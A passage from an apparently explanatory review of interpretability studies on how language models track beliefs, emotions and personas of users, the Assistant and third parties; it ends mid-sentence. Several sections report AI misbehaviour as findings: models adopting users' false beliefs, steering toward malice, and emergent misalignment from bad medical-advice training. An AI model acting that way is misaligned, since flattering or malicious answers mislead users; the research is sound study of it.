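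They demonstrated this on sentences in which two friends find a mango and one gives it to the other. With a flexible, non-linear transformation, they got a perfect match between a simple name-tracking algorithm and language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear transformations, the match became close only as training progressed, roughly in line with the model's ability. Even then, the match was sometimes better than the model's own accuracy, so a linear search isn't completely reliable either. Testing generalisation provides another check, because the match broke down when the test sentences used names that the search hadn't seen.

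Distributed alignment search, which is linear as Steele and colleagues use it, can fail even when it has many dimensions to use, so success with only a few is informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the digit that a model carries from one column to the next in arithmetic. The search could use about half of a 4,096-dimensional state, but its swaps produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% of cases in one version of the model and 12.5% in another.

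But a linear search can mislead in a different way, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed. Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for belief and −1 for reality, but no later layer reads it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 in both cases. A search might choose the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Copying along v from the belief state into the reality state then gives

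(−1, 0) + [v·(1, 0) − v·(−1, 0)]v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the answer changes, although neither text normally uses that number. The swap has activated a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues found real examples of this in the internal layers of models, but argued that it is less likely in the residual stream, where Steele and colleagues intervene.

Researchers dispute how important this illusion is. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that good explanations would also count as illusions under the definition, and that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. A related concern applies to simpler methods. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues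 (2025) found that several common interventions, including the averaged differences that Feng and Steinhardt used, produce states unlike those a model has by itself. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but not if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive.

Steele and colleagues designed several controls with Sutter and colleagues' objection in mind. They restricted the search to linear subspaces, tested them on new examples and compared every effect with that of a random subspace. They also argue that a subspace that fitted the training examples by accident wouldn't be expected to produce the rest of their pattern, in which a slot trained on belief also works for reality but the routers aren't interchangeable. The wrong colour in the donor text is a particularly useful control because it shows that the swap doesn't simply insert an answer.

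The researchers treat the removal experiment as evidence that the model normally uses the routers. The experiment gives some support for this because it doesn't import anything from another text, but it can't rule out a dormant pathway. In the example with two numbers, removing v from the belief state (1, 0) leaves (½, −½). The second number has changed again, this time toward the reality answer, which matches what the researchers observed when they removed the belief router. The random subspaces are also a fairly weak comparison, since a random direction will usually contain less of the variation between texts than a trained one.

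The evidence for routers depends more on searching for the right subspace than the evidence for binding IDs does. Feng and Steinhardt could swap markers using simple averages. When Steele and colleagues tried an average difference between contexts in Qwen2.5-3B, it changed 58% of answers, the same share as a random direction. A trained subspace with four dimensions changed all of them.

One control failed in the Qwen models. Copying the belief router into a question that is already about belief should leave the answer unchanged, but sometimes it disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues trace this to donor states slightly outside the range those questions normally produce, a problem Grant and colleagues describe. In Mistral, the same control was uninformative because copying the router preserved the answer about as often as copying a random subspace did.

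## Are the user, the Assistant and third parties tracked in the same way?

The belief router selects what someone believes over what is true, but when several characters have beliefs, the model must also identify whose belief is relevant. In a chat, the user and the Assistant both call themselves "I", and either can mention people outside the conversation. The most detailed comparison of how a model tracks the user, the Assistant and third parties concerns emotions, which a model can attribute to a character much as it attributes a home or a belief. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied how the model represents emotions as concepts and left open whether it feels any.

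### Directions for emotions

The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. Each story had to show a character feeling the emotion without naming it. They averaged the model's residual stream over all the stories for one emotion, then subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave one direction for each emotion, such as "afraid" or "calm". The researchers' probes measure how far the model's state at a given token points in one of these directions. Steering the model along some of them changed which activities it preferred, so the directions can affect what it writes.

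In a chat, the probe readings change when the turn passes from one speaker to the other. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone from their own, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated (0.11) with readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The readings at the colon correlated more strongly with the tone of the reply (0.87) than those from the user's message did (0.59).

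The probes can also register emotions other than the speaker's. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" reading rose in the later layers while the model was still processing the cheerful message. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the readings as local, meaning they reflect whichever emotion matters most for the next stretch of text. That is usually the speaker's own emotion, but here it was closer to the alarm a bystander would feel.

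### Two people in the same text

To test whether the model attaches emotions to particular people, the researchers wrote 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions and are then both mentioned again. For example, Maria might be furious and her friend calm when Maria decides to phone her. The word "her" has no emotional content of its own, and the "calm" reading at that word is low in the early layers. It rises in later layers, while the "furious" reading stays low. The same happens for the other person, so the model seems to retrieve each person's emotion when the text returns to that person.

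This looks like binding, and it happens without a question prompting it. A lookback could produce the same pattern, with the pronoun supplying a pointer to the friend and attention fetching "calm". But any working method of binding would retrieve the right emotion, and Sofroniew and colleagues only read the model's states in this experiment. They didn't swap markers between the two people, so the result doesn't show whether the model found the friend by the order in which they were mentioned, by the words that describe her or in some other way.

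### Whose emotion, and on whose turn?

The main experiment on speakers used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant. A model wrote them from instructions that gave each speaker a random emotion, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. The researchers could then estimate a direction for melancholy in four ways, depending on whose melancholy it was and whose words the model was processing:

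| | During the Human's turns | During the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| **The Human's emotion** | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| **The Assistant's emotion** | Other speaker | Present speaker |

If the model represented emotions by identity, the two directions in each row should match, so the Assistant's melancholy would have the same direction whether the Assistant was speaking or listening. If the model represented them by conversational role, the directions should match along the diagonals, so the Assistant's melancholy during its own turns would match the Human's melancholy during the Human's turns.

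For each emotion, the two present-speaker directions were highly similar, and so were the two other-speaker directions. But the present-speaker and other-speaker directions for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, so a reading along one gives almost no information about a reading along the other. Directions from the original stories were closer to the present-speaker set than to the other-speaker set. Emotions with similar directions in the present-speaker set also tended to have similar directions in the other-speaker set.

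When the user replies to a melancholy Assistant, the model's representation of the Assistant's melancholy moves from one direction to another, then moves back when the Assistant speaks again. The researchers then replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with the names of generic characters, and in a further version they presented the dialogue as a story that the Assistant was telling. The resulting directions were again very similar to the originals. The directions therefore represent a role in the conversation that any speaker can fill, and are not specific to the Assistant.

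### A role is not a binding ID

Conversational roles differ from the markers in the Alice and Bob experiments because speakers swap roles at every turn, while Alice keeps the same label however often the text mentions her. A role also identifies a person only when there are two speakers. In a group chat, "the other speaker" could be anyone except the person talking, so the model would need more information to tell them apart. All of these dialogues had two speakers, so the model never needed that information.

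The way the researchers calculated the directions matters too. On Feng and Steinhardt's account, a state is the sum of its content and its marker. For emotion e and a speaker with marker k, that would be f(e) + b(k). Sofroniew and colleagues made their story directions by subtracting the average over all emotions. If they did the same for the dialogues, then for a fixed speaker the calculation is

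[f(e) + b(k)] − [average of f + b(k)] = f(e) − average of f

If the model added a constant "this is the Assistant" vector to everything the Assistant says, that vector would cancel out, and the Human and Assistant emotion directions would still match. Their similarity therefore shows that the model represents both speakers' emotions in the same format, but it doesn't show whether the model also tags the speakers. No experiment in the study locates a binding ID.

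The present-speaker and other-speaker directions differ. If the role were just a label added to a common emotion vector, the same sum would cancel it too, and the two directions would match. The model therefore seems to have something more like two slots for emotion, one for whoever is talking and one for the other party. This differs from Steele and colleagues' result for colours, where a subspace trained on belief also worked for reality.

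Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have missed representations specific to the Assistant. The emotions in their dialogues were also random, so many of the assistants must have behaved quite unlike Claude, and anything that post-training attached to Claude's normal manner may have been absent.

In a separate comparison, the researchers used the same emotion probes on the model before and after post-training. The two versions' readings just before the Assistant's reply had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training raised readings for restrained emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective", and lowered them for "playful" and "enthusiastic". Because the probes were the same, the comparison could detect a change in which emotions the model assigns to the Assistant, but not a new way of representing them.

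### A record of someone's emotion, or a reaction to it?

The other-speaker directions may contain more than the other person's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a neutral greeting and steered its reply. Steering along the present-speaker direction for "afraid" made it write as though it were frightened, while steering along the other-speaker direction made it reassure the user. The other-speaker direction for "angry" made it apologise for an inconvenience nobody had mentioned. Some emotions gave less clear results, and some steered replies were barely coherent.

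The same pattern appears in the geometry. The present-speaker emotions closest to the other speaker's anger were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosines of 0.33 to 0.36. The closest to the other speaker's fear was "valiant", although "paranoid" and "afraid" were also among the closest. In general, an intense emotion in one speaker went with a calmer one in the other (a correlation of −0.47), but the pleasantness of the two speakers' emotions was almost uncorrelated (0.07).

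One explanation is that the model represents what the user feels and uses this to choose a reaction. Another is that the averages captured the reactions themselves, because people tend to apologise to someone who is angry. Assigning the two speakers' emotions at random should prevent this, but Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the model may have written contrite replies to an angry person more convincingly than delighted ones. To the extent that the directions encode reactions, it is less surprising that they are nearly orthogonal to the present-speaker directions, because being angry is different from placating an angry person.

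### The search for a lasting emotional state

A person who gets bad news stays sad while talking about something else. If a model kept the Assistant's mood in the same way, some part of its activations should represent that mood at every token of the Assistant's turns. To look for this signal, the researchers trained a classifier on dialogues in which an introduction gives a character one of 15 emotions. The character shows the emotion in some dialogues, and in others hides it, discusses a neutral topic, writes a story or talks about other people.

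On dialogues not used in training, the classifier identified the emotion correctly in 39% of cases when the topic was neutral and in 71% to 83% under the other four conditions, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on a large collection of ordinary documents, its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

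A related search for representations of hidden emotions found representations of the act of hiding them. The hidden-anger direction, for instance, was active when someone who might well be angry denied it. Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model in a scene about David, whose grandmother has just died. He says that he feels lost without her when the model isn't steered, but that he is fine when it is steered along the hidden-sadness direction.

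They suggest that the model could still hold a lasting state in a nonlinear form, which their probes would miss, or in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can fetch it when it becomes relevant. The second possibility fits the result for the 16 pairs of people, whose emotions reappeared only when the text mentioned them again. It also resembles a lookback, in which information about the drink stays at the drink's token until a question requires it. An Assistant that sounds gloomy for a whole conversation may therefore be retrieving that gloom again at each step. Nobody has traced the attention heads that would do this for emotions, so this explanation of the negative result is still a hypothesis.

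### "I believe" and "James believes"

There is evidence that models treat the beliefs of speakers and third parties differently. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that includes very simple questions about what someone believes. In the first-person version, a user states a belief beginning "I believe that" and then asks "Do I believe that?" about the same claim. In the third-person version, James has the belief and the question is about him. The correct answer is always yes, whether or not the claim is true.

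The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), tested 24 models and found a large gap when the beliefs were false:

| Whose false belief | Models before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| The user's ("I believe") | 52.5% | 62.6% |
| A third party's ("James believes") | 79% | 95% |

According to a Nature Asia press release on the study (2025), the newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. For third-person beliefs, the drop was 1.6%. DeepSeek R1 acknowledged over 90% of users' true beliefs but 14.4% of false ones. The newer models include any from May 2024 onward, so these figures may not reflect current systems.

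This can't be a simple failure of binding, because the prompt contains one person and one belief, stated a sentence earlier. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering the question. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten open models on 18 ways of expressing a belief. The gap between true and false claims depended heavily on the wording. The models did 50 percentage points better on true claims with "I vaguely remember" and 28 points better with "I believe", but 14 points better on false claims with "I seriously doubt".

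In their most useful test, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction about checking the facts. Telling the models not to check raised their average accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and similar expressions, while telling them that they must check lowered it to 37.2%. So the models can usually report the user's belief, but they often answer whether the belief is true instead. Reducing Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer also raised its accuracy on false claims, from 59% to 71%, but this had little or no clear benefit in the other nine models.

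These experiments didn't include third parties, so they don't directly explain why James gets better treatment. A plausible reason is that chatbots learn to correct users, whereas James isn't in the conversation to benefit from a correction. In that case, the model could have learned to respond differently to the user's beliefs and James's even if it stored both in the same way.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included "I believe the right answer is" followed by a wrong option, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average. They chose it less often, by an average of 13.6%, when the prompt used "They believe" instead. The first-person wording also changed the models' internal states more, mostly in the last layers, and the two wordings produced separate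 clusters of states.

Models reject the user's false beliefs on KaBLE, where the question is what the user believes, and adopt them on the multiple-choice test, where the question is what is true. These results are compatible because the questions differ. In both tests, models have more trouble keeping belief and truth apart when the believer is the user. The comparison is loose, because the two studies tested different models on different tasks.

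Grammatical person seems to matter more than other facts about the speaker. When Wang, Li and colleagues had the user claim to be a beginner or an expert, the rate of agreement changed by no more than 4.4% in any model, and the internal states for different levels of expertise largely overlapped. In all these tests, though, "I" is the user. No model had to report a belief that the prompt had given to the Assistant, so the tests compare only the user and third parties.

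### Belief heads

If models handle one person's beliefs differently from another's, they might use different attention heads. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, report separate heads for "personal belief" and "attributed belief". Mechanist itself, a system of AI agents that proposes and tests hypotheses about language models, did most of the experimental work. In one example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. An attributed-belief question asks where James thinks the final is. A personal-belief question asks where it really is, and tests whether the model keeps to what it knows after reading about James's mistake. "Personal belief" therefore doesn't mean a belief stated in the first person.

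Mechanist searched for the heads whose weights matter most to each kind of question. For each weight θ it calculated

F = average of (∂s/∂θ)²

where s is the log probability of the right answer. A weight scores highly if a small change in it would greatly affect that answer. Mechanist combined these scores for each head, left out heads that were important for plain factual questions, and then set the output of the best candidates to zero.

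In Pythia-1B, removing one attention head reduced accuracy on questions about what James thinks from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about reality stayed at 71%. Removing three other heads reduced accuracy on reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. The scoring compares only the true answer and the believed one, so without those three heads the model preferred James's belief, Los Angeles, to the true answer, New Jersey, in 79% of the questions about reality.

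The heads don't overlap in the four models for which the researchers list both sets. In this table, 4.1 means head 1 in layer 4, and the layers count from zero:

| Model | Attributed belief | Personal belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 4.1 | 9.1, 7.5, 12.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 2.11 | 9.9, 11.9, 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.10 | 20.9, 14.3, 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.9 | 16.10, 20.4, 0.3 |

The selection rules partly guarantee this separation. A set of heads counted as a success only if removing it reduced accuracy on the other kind of belief question by no more than 10 percentage points, so a head that was vital to both kinds would have failed. Finding heads that pass is still informative, but it doesn't show that the two tasks share nothing important. In larger models the personal-belief set grows, reaching 25 heads in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B. The researchers don't list those heads, so readers can't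 check them for overlap.

The split may have a simpler explanation that gives belief no special role. "Los Angeles" is in the prompt, while the model has to recall "New Jersey" from its weights, so one set of heads may help copy answers from the context and the other may help recall them from training. The attributed-belief heads in the Qwen models support this reading because both are in the first layer, where a head can compare words but the model has done little of the processing needed to track who believes what. Steele and colleagues avoided the problem by putting both the believed colour and the real one in the text.

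Behavioural tests of larger models suggest that reporting a belief is still harder than reporting the truth. In multiple-choice tests, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to the truth at least 99.6% of the time, but when asked about a belief they gave the believed answer in only 49%, 55% and 69% of cases. Scores for third-person beliefs were much higher on KaBLE, perhaps because the model only has to say yes to a claim it has just read. Wang, Fang and colleagues give one score per model and don't separate beliefs held by "I" from those held by James.

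Their data could have supported that comparison, since it includes versions of each question for "I", James and Mary, but Mechanist used only James and Mary to find the heads. One example hints that the heads also work for a speaker. A prompt stated that the speaker wrongly believed hydrogen to have atomic number 3. When asked what the speaker thought, a model gave the true number, 1, but amplifying the attributed-belief head changed its answer to 3. A third of the belief questions in the final test were in the first person. Amplifying the heads raised Pythia-1B's overall accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, but the researchers don't report how much of that gain came from questions about "I".

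## Is playing a character represented differently from describing one?

A user can ask a chatbot for a story about a dog called Poppy, or tell the chatbot that it is Poppy and talk to her. Either way, the model has to predict what Poppy does and says. If the tagging account's third claim is right and a persona is one more tagged character, the model should mark both Poppies in the same way. Any difference must come from the surrounding text, because a transformer computes the same states for the same tokens whether it wrote them or read them.

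In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers work out what a feature means from the texts in which it is active, or from how the output changes when they amplify it.

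### Answering as Poppy and writing a story

The main model studied was Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google. It answered everyday messages either as the Assistant or as one of four personas: Jamy, a janitor in a CD shop; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and Poppy. The messages were emotional because the researchers expected strong feelings to bring out differences between speakers. In a third setting, the model wrote stories whose characters expressed an emotion.

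They recorded features at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, at "you" in the user's message and at "I" in the model's text. They kept features that were common, differed between settings, persisted when the prompt was reworded and had a clear effect when amplified or suppressed. This reduced tens of thousands of features to 108 in an early layer, 225 in a middle layer and 196 in a late layer.

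Eleven of these features concern the Assistant's traits or its nature. Amplifying one makes the speaker comfort the user, for example, and amplifying another makes it describe itself as a language model. The researchers found nine similar features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of samples in which such a feature was active, averaged over the features:

| Model | Assistant | Assigned persona | Story |
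|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 83% | 51% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74% | 56% | 0.03% |

The averages for personas cover a wide range. In Gemma, the comforting feature was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona. A feature for being an artificial system was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the persona, and a feature for being Google's Gemma in 11% to 68%. Both of these features were therefore active in some samples even when the persona was Poppy the dog.

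Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona keeps a core of Assistant features and adds its own, mostly in later layers. In the early layer, the Assistant and all four personas shared 24 features. By the late layer they shared 9, and features for things like dogs, teaching and machinery had appeared. Stories shared only 1, 7 and 4 features with the Assistant in the three layers, while the personas shared 30, 44 and 24.

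Part of this gap may come from the difference in task. Poppy is answering an upset user, just as the Assistant does, but a story has no upset user, so a feature for comforting the user could be inactive there whoever the character is. The study also used different characters for role-play and stories, so it never compared Poppy in a chat with Poppy in a story. A fairer test would have her comfort a crying user in a chat and a crying neighbour in a story.

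### Adding the Assistant to a character

Steering gives somewhat stronger evidence, because the researchers could add an Assistant feature to a story and see whether a character picked it up. If d is the feature's direction and m its highest activation in the dataset, they changed the state x at every token to

x + αmd

with α set to 2 or −2. They did this on four prompts about the Assistant's identity, four role-plays and four requests for stories. Another language model judged the results, and its judgments of individual replies matched a human reader's about 92% of the time.

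In one role-play, the model played Lyra, an elven archivist. When the researchers amplified a feature for inviting questions, Lyra remained an archivist but kept asking whether the user had any questions. Five of Gemma's six trait features changed the Assistant and the personas in this way without changing characters in stories. The three early features for the Assistant's nature showed the same pattern, but the two later ones did affect story characters. In Llama, none of the nine features changed a story character. When they affected a story at all, the Assistant appeared as a separate voice, for instance by addressing the user while writing the story.

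The steering was strong enough to push the model well outside its normal range, so the researchers repeated the test with 50 random directions per layer at similar strengths. None produced Assistant-like behaviour. The choice of stories is a bigger worry, because one prompt asked for a story about the last robot on an abandoned space station, who has nobody to offer help to.

### What role-play and stories share

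A second group of features is active for personas and stories but rarely for the Assistant. Danilov and colleagues call the state these features produce Immersive Simulation Mode. The clearest examples in Gemma are a launch feature, which is active briefly as the reply begins, and a speech feature, which stays active through long stretches of a character's speech. Llama has a single feature that seems to have a similar function.

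| Share of samples in which the feature was active | Assistant | Personas | Story on request | Continuing a given story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, launch | 8% | 91% to 100% | 100% | 21% |
| Gemma, speech | 4% | 45% to 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 99.8% to 100% | 100% | 86% |

The 45% belongs to Jane, whose style is closest to the Assistant's.

Without steering, Lyra adjusts her spectacles, smooths her velvet robe and introduces herself as Archivist of the Grand Repository of Eldoria. With the speech feature suppressed, she says, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." The theatrical detail is gone, but the model still gives the right name and job. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that the immersive features control how the model plays Lyra, while the facts about her influence the answer separately.

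A persona therefore shares the core features with the Assistant and the immersive features with story characters.

The Assistant can also become immersed. Gemma's speech feature was active in 23% of the Assistant's samples when the user expressed stress and 16% when the user expressed anger. Danilov and colleagues extended 12 emotional prompts into ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Gemma's speech feature was strongly active from the first reply, whereas Llama's started at zero and reached its usual level for personas by the fourth turn. Both features stayed almost inactive in 12 neutral conversations. The researchers connect these results with the drift away from the Assistant that Lu and colleagues measured in larger models.

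### A direction that predates the Assistant

Danilov and colleagues used only four personas. Lu and colleagues used 275 roles, from gamers and lawyers to oracles and hives, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions and averaged the model's activations over its responses, leaving out responses in which it didn't take on the role. They then used principal component analysis to find how the roles differed.

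In all three models, characters varied most along a direction that ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters to evaluators, consultants and similar roles. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. It was somewhere in the middle on the other main directions, so it seems to be extreme in only one respect. The Assistant Axis, the difference between the default Assistant and the average role, points in much the same direction as the one with the most variation.

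Much of this structure exists before a model learns to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 the chat version's responses and found nearly the same main directions. They also used the axis from chat models to steer base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led to completions that described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the study for general readers, describes the axes from pre-trained and post-trained models as very similar.

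In the first of these tests, the base model was reading text rather than answering as a character. Its directions were still similar to those of the other version of Gemma, which suggests that a model represents how Assistant-like a speaker is in much the same way whether or not that speaker is its own persona. But both versions processed the same text, which may account for some of the similarity.

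In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used activations from a described character to change a model's own persona. They gave base versions of OLMo-3-7B a description of a man called Alex who wants to cause harm, and had them continue passages such as one in which Alex finds his neighbour's wallet. They did the same with a harmless Alex, then subtracted the average activations for the harmless Alex from those for the harmful one. Adding the resulting direction to the chat version of the model made its own replies more malicious.

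The same method worked for sycophancy and rudeness, and less well for humour. Even directions from a model only 0.22% of the way through pre-training affected the finished chatbot. So a described character's malice and the chatbot's own malice have at least partly the same representation, much as two speakers' emotions do. But the subtraction would have removed any marker for Alex himself, because both versions of the passage are about him.

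This is compatible with personas having features that story characters lack. A model can represent malice the same way for both personas and story characters, and still add Assistant features only when it answers a user.

### From the prompt to the reply

A persona in a system prompt can be thousands of words away from the reply it is meant to shape, so the model needs some way to carry it forward. *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, divides this process into three stages:

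1. The model gathers clues about the requested character.
2. It combines them into a stable intention to act as that character.
3. It turns the intention into words.

The paper examines why chatbots slip back into a generic helpful style during long role-plays. Often, the requested personality is still present in the model's states but is too weak to overcome the default. The researchers tested a small adjustment that strengthens this signal while the model writes, without retraining it. The adjustment largely preserved the model's general reasoning and made characters more consistent in long conversations, which supports the idea that a weak signal causes the drift. This explanation also fits Danilov and colleagues' finding that a persona keeps many Assistant features, since the default would then be present throughout the role-play.

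*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) reports part of a similar process, in which early layers turn the words that name a persona into richer representations and attention in the middle layers uses these to shape the answer. A circuit described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, includes a further step specific to playing a character. A model told "You are a preschool student" answers that it doesn't know the square root of 27 and suggests playing with blocks. The words "preschool student" lead to a representation of preschool-age children, which then leads to a representation of role-playing as a child.

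Fetching persona information from earlier words resembles a lookback, but it needn't involve a marker for whom the information is about, because a system prompt usually describes only one persona. A test for binding would need a prompt that gives facts about both the persona and somebody else, so that the model could confuse the two.

### Do the speaker's own facts have a different marker?

The third claim of the tagging account looks too strong if taken literally. A persona the model plays seems to have Assistant features that a character in a story lacks, even allowing for the difference in task. But these features concern traits and style, and don't show how the model records that Poppy, not the cat next door, buried the bone.

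Danilov and colleagues' method would probably have missed a shared marker for such facts. They discarded features that were about equally active in all settings, which would include a marker that every character gets. They also looked at pronouns and the boundaries between turns, whereas Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs at names and attributes. The study is also a poor guide to how a large model keeps track of facts in a long role-play, because the models were small, the replies were only 50 tokens long, and the messages were all emotional.

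Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) came closer to the question in *Slot Machines*. Their main experiments used Qwen3-32B and lists of eight characters, with four sentences about each character that implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. They trained a probe that could learn several encodings of the same trait and choose between them at each full stop. With it, they found one slot for the current character and another for the previous one. The directions for a trait in the two slots were almost unrelated.

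In a further version, the user and the Assistant took turns describing people in a game. They mostly described third parties, but each described itself in one turn. The Assistant's self-description began "Me: I wake at dawn without alarms". The probe recovered the speakers' own traits from the same slots as everyone else's, and about as accurately. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a much larger Qwen model also didn't treat self-descriptions differently. No slot belonged permanently to the user or the Assistant. For example, one slot held descriptions the current speaker had given earlier.

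This is the best evidence so far that a model stores facts about its own persona the same way it stores facts about others, but it has two weaknesses. The Assistant's self-description was a prepared text in a list of characters, so the model may have treated "Me" as just another name in the list. And a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Bogdan and Lindsey did test use for third parties. When they transplanted states to swap two characters' traits, the model changed its answer about which of them was tall. They didn't try this with a self-description, and a slot for the current character is also different from a marker that identifies one character among several.

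### A direct test

No published study appears to have swapped binding IDs or ordering IDs between a character the model describes and a persona it speaks as. Researchers could adapt CausalToM, the set of stories about people filling containers, for this. Suppose the system prompt gives the model the role of Carla, and the story is "Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then you fill an opaque cup with coffee." Neither character can see what the other does.

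It may seem natural to ask Carla what is in the bottle, then swap Bob's marker into the question in place of hers. This wouldn't be informative. Bob is an ordinary described character, so his marker should lead to his beer however the model marks Carla. The test has to use a marker from elsewhere to reach *her* coffee:

1. Check that the model can answer questions about both people, including "What do you believe the cup contains?"
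2. Search for the subspace that holds a character's marker in ordinary third-person stories. Search again in stories where one character is the speaker, and combine the two subspaces.
3. Ask, "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" The right answer is "unknown".
4. At "Bob" in the question, replace the contents of the combined subspace with those from a question about someone in another story. Leave the state at "cup" alone.

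The donor can be a described character who comes second in the other story, a speaker who comes second or a speaker who comes first. The possible ways of marking the speaker predict different answers:

| How the model marks the speaker | Donor: described character, second | Donor: speaker, second | Donor: speaker, first |
|---|---|---|---|
| By order of mention, like anyone else | Coffee | Coffee | Unknown |
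| By order of mention, in a separate subspace | Unknown | Coffee | Unknown |
| With a "self" marker, whatever the order | Unknown | Coffee | Coffee |
| With no marker that a question can match | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The tagging account predicts the first row. The transplanted marker means "the second character", and together with the cup's marker it matches the address at "coffee", even though the donor was never the speaker. In the second and third rows, the model still uses a lookback for its persona, but markers from described characters don't match. We would expect the last row if the persona were a setting that affects the whole reply.

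An answer of "unknown" is weak evidence by itself, because a swap that failed for technical reasons would also produce it. The researchers would first have to show that the swap produces "coffee" when Carla is an ordinary third person. It probably would, since a similar swap worked in Prakash and colleagues' stories.

The model might also treat "you" differently from "Carla" for reasons unrelated to speaking. A version in which the user says "then I fill an opaque cup with coffee" would help separate the effect of the pronoun from the effect of speaking. If the user's marker were interchangeable with a described character's and the persona's weren't, the difference would probably come from the persona being the one who answers. A version without the system prompt would make "you" the default Assistant and show whether an assigned persona is a special case.

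Even a positive result would not show where the match takes place, because the swap would alter the residual stream and not the queries and keys, as the router experiments by Steele and colleagues did. The experiment also needs a larger model than either of the two Danilov and colleagues used, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got most of the original CausalToM questions wrong.

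## Does speaking as a character change what the model represents as true?

Checking what a model represents as true while it plays a persona is another, less direct way to compare personas with described characters. When a story says that Anna thinks a red cup is blue, a capable model keeps track of both colours and can answer correctly about either the cup or Anna's belief. If it stores a persona's beliefs in the same way, under the persona's own marker, then a model playing Charles Darwin should be able to assert that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists no longer believe in, without changing its general record of what is true. If that record does change, the model isn't treating Darwin's beliefs as it treats Anna's.

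If the model's record of what is true stays the same when it speaks as a character, that would fit the tagging account but wouldn't prove it, because a setting that changed only how the model talks would also leave the record unchanged.

### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types such as a Victorian spiritualist. Historical figures suit the purpose because researchers know both what is true today and roughly what each person believed. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 statements of each kind. These are examples for Darwin:

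| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **False today** | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| **True today** | Species evolve by natural selection | Continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood. They cover matching topics and differ in whether the persona would agree with them.

The researchers induced the personas in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in four ways. They described the character in a system prompt, put up to 32 first-person questions and answers about the character's life in the context, or fine-tuned the models on 300 answers in character. The fourth method was the open character training of Maiya and colleagues, which trains a model on a written constitution for the character and on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

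For comparison, they trained models on bad medical advice. This causes emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The effect on Llama's behaviour was modest, with 6% of its answers to open-ended questions clearly misaligned.

A truth probe measured the general record. The researchers trained it on the model's activations for 800 true and 800 false statements, then placed each test statement on a scale set by that model's own readings. If p(s) is the probe's output for statement s, the score is

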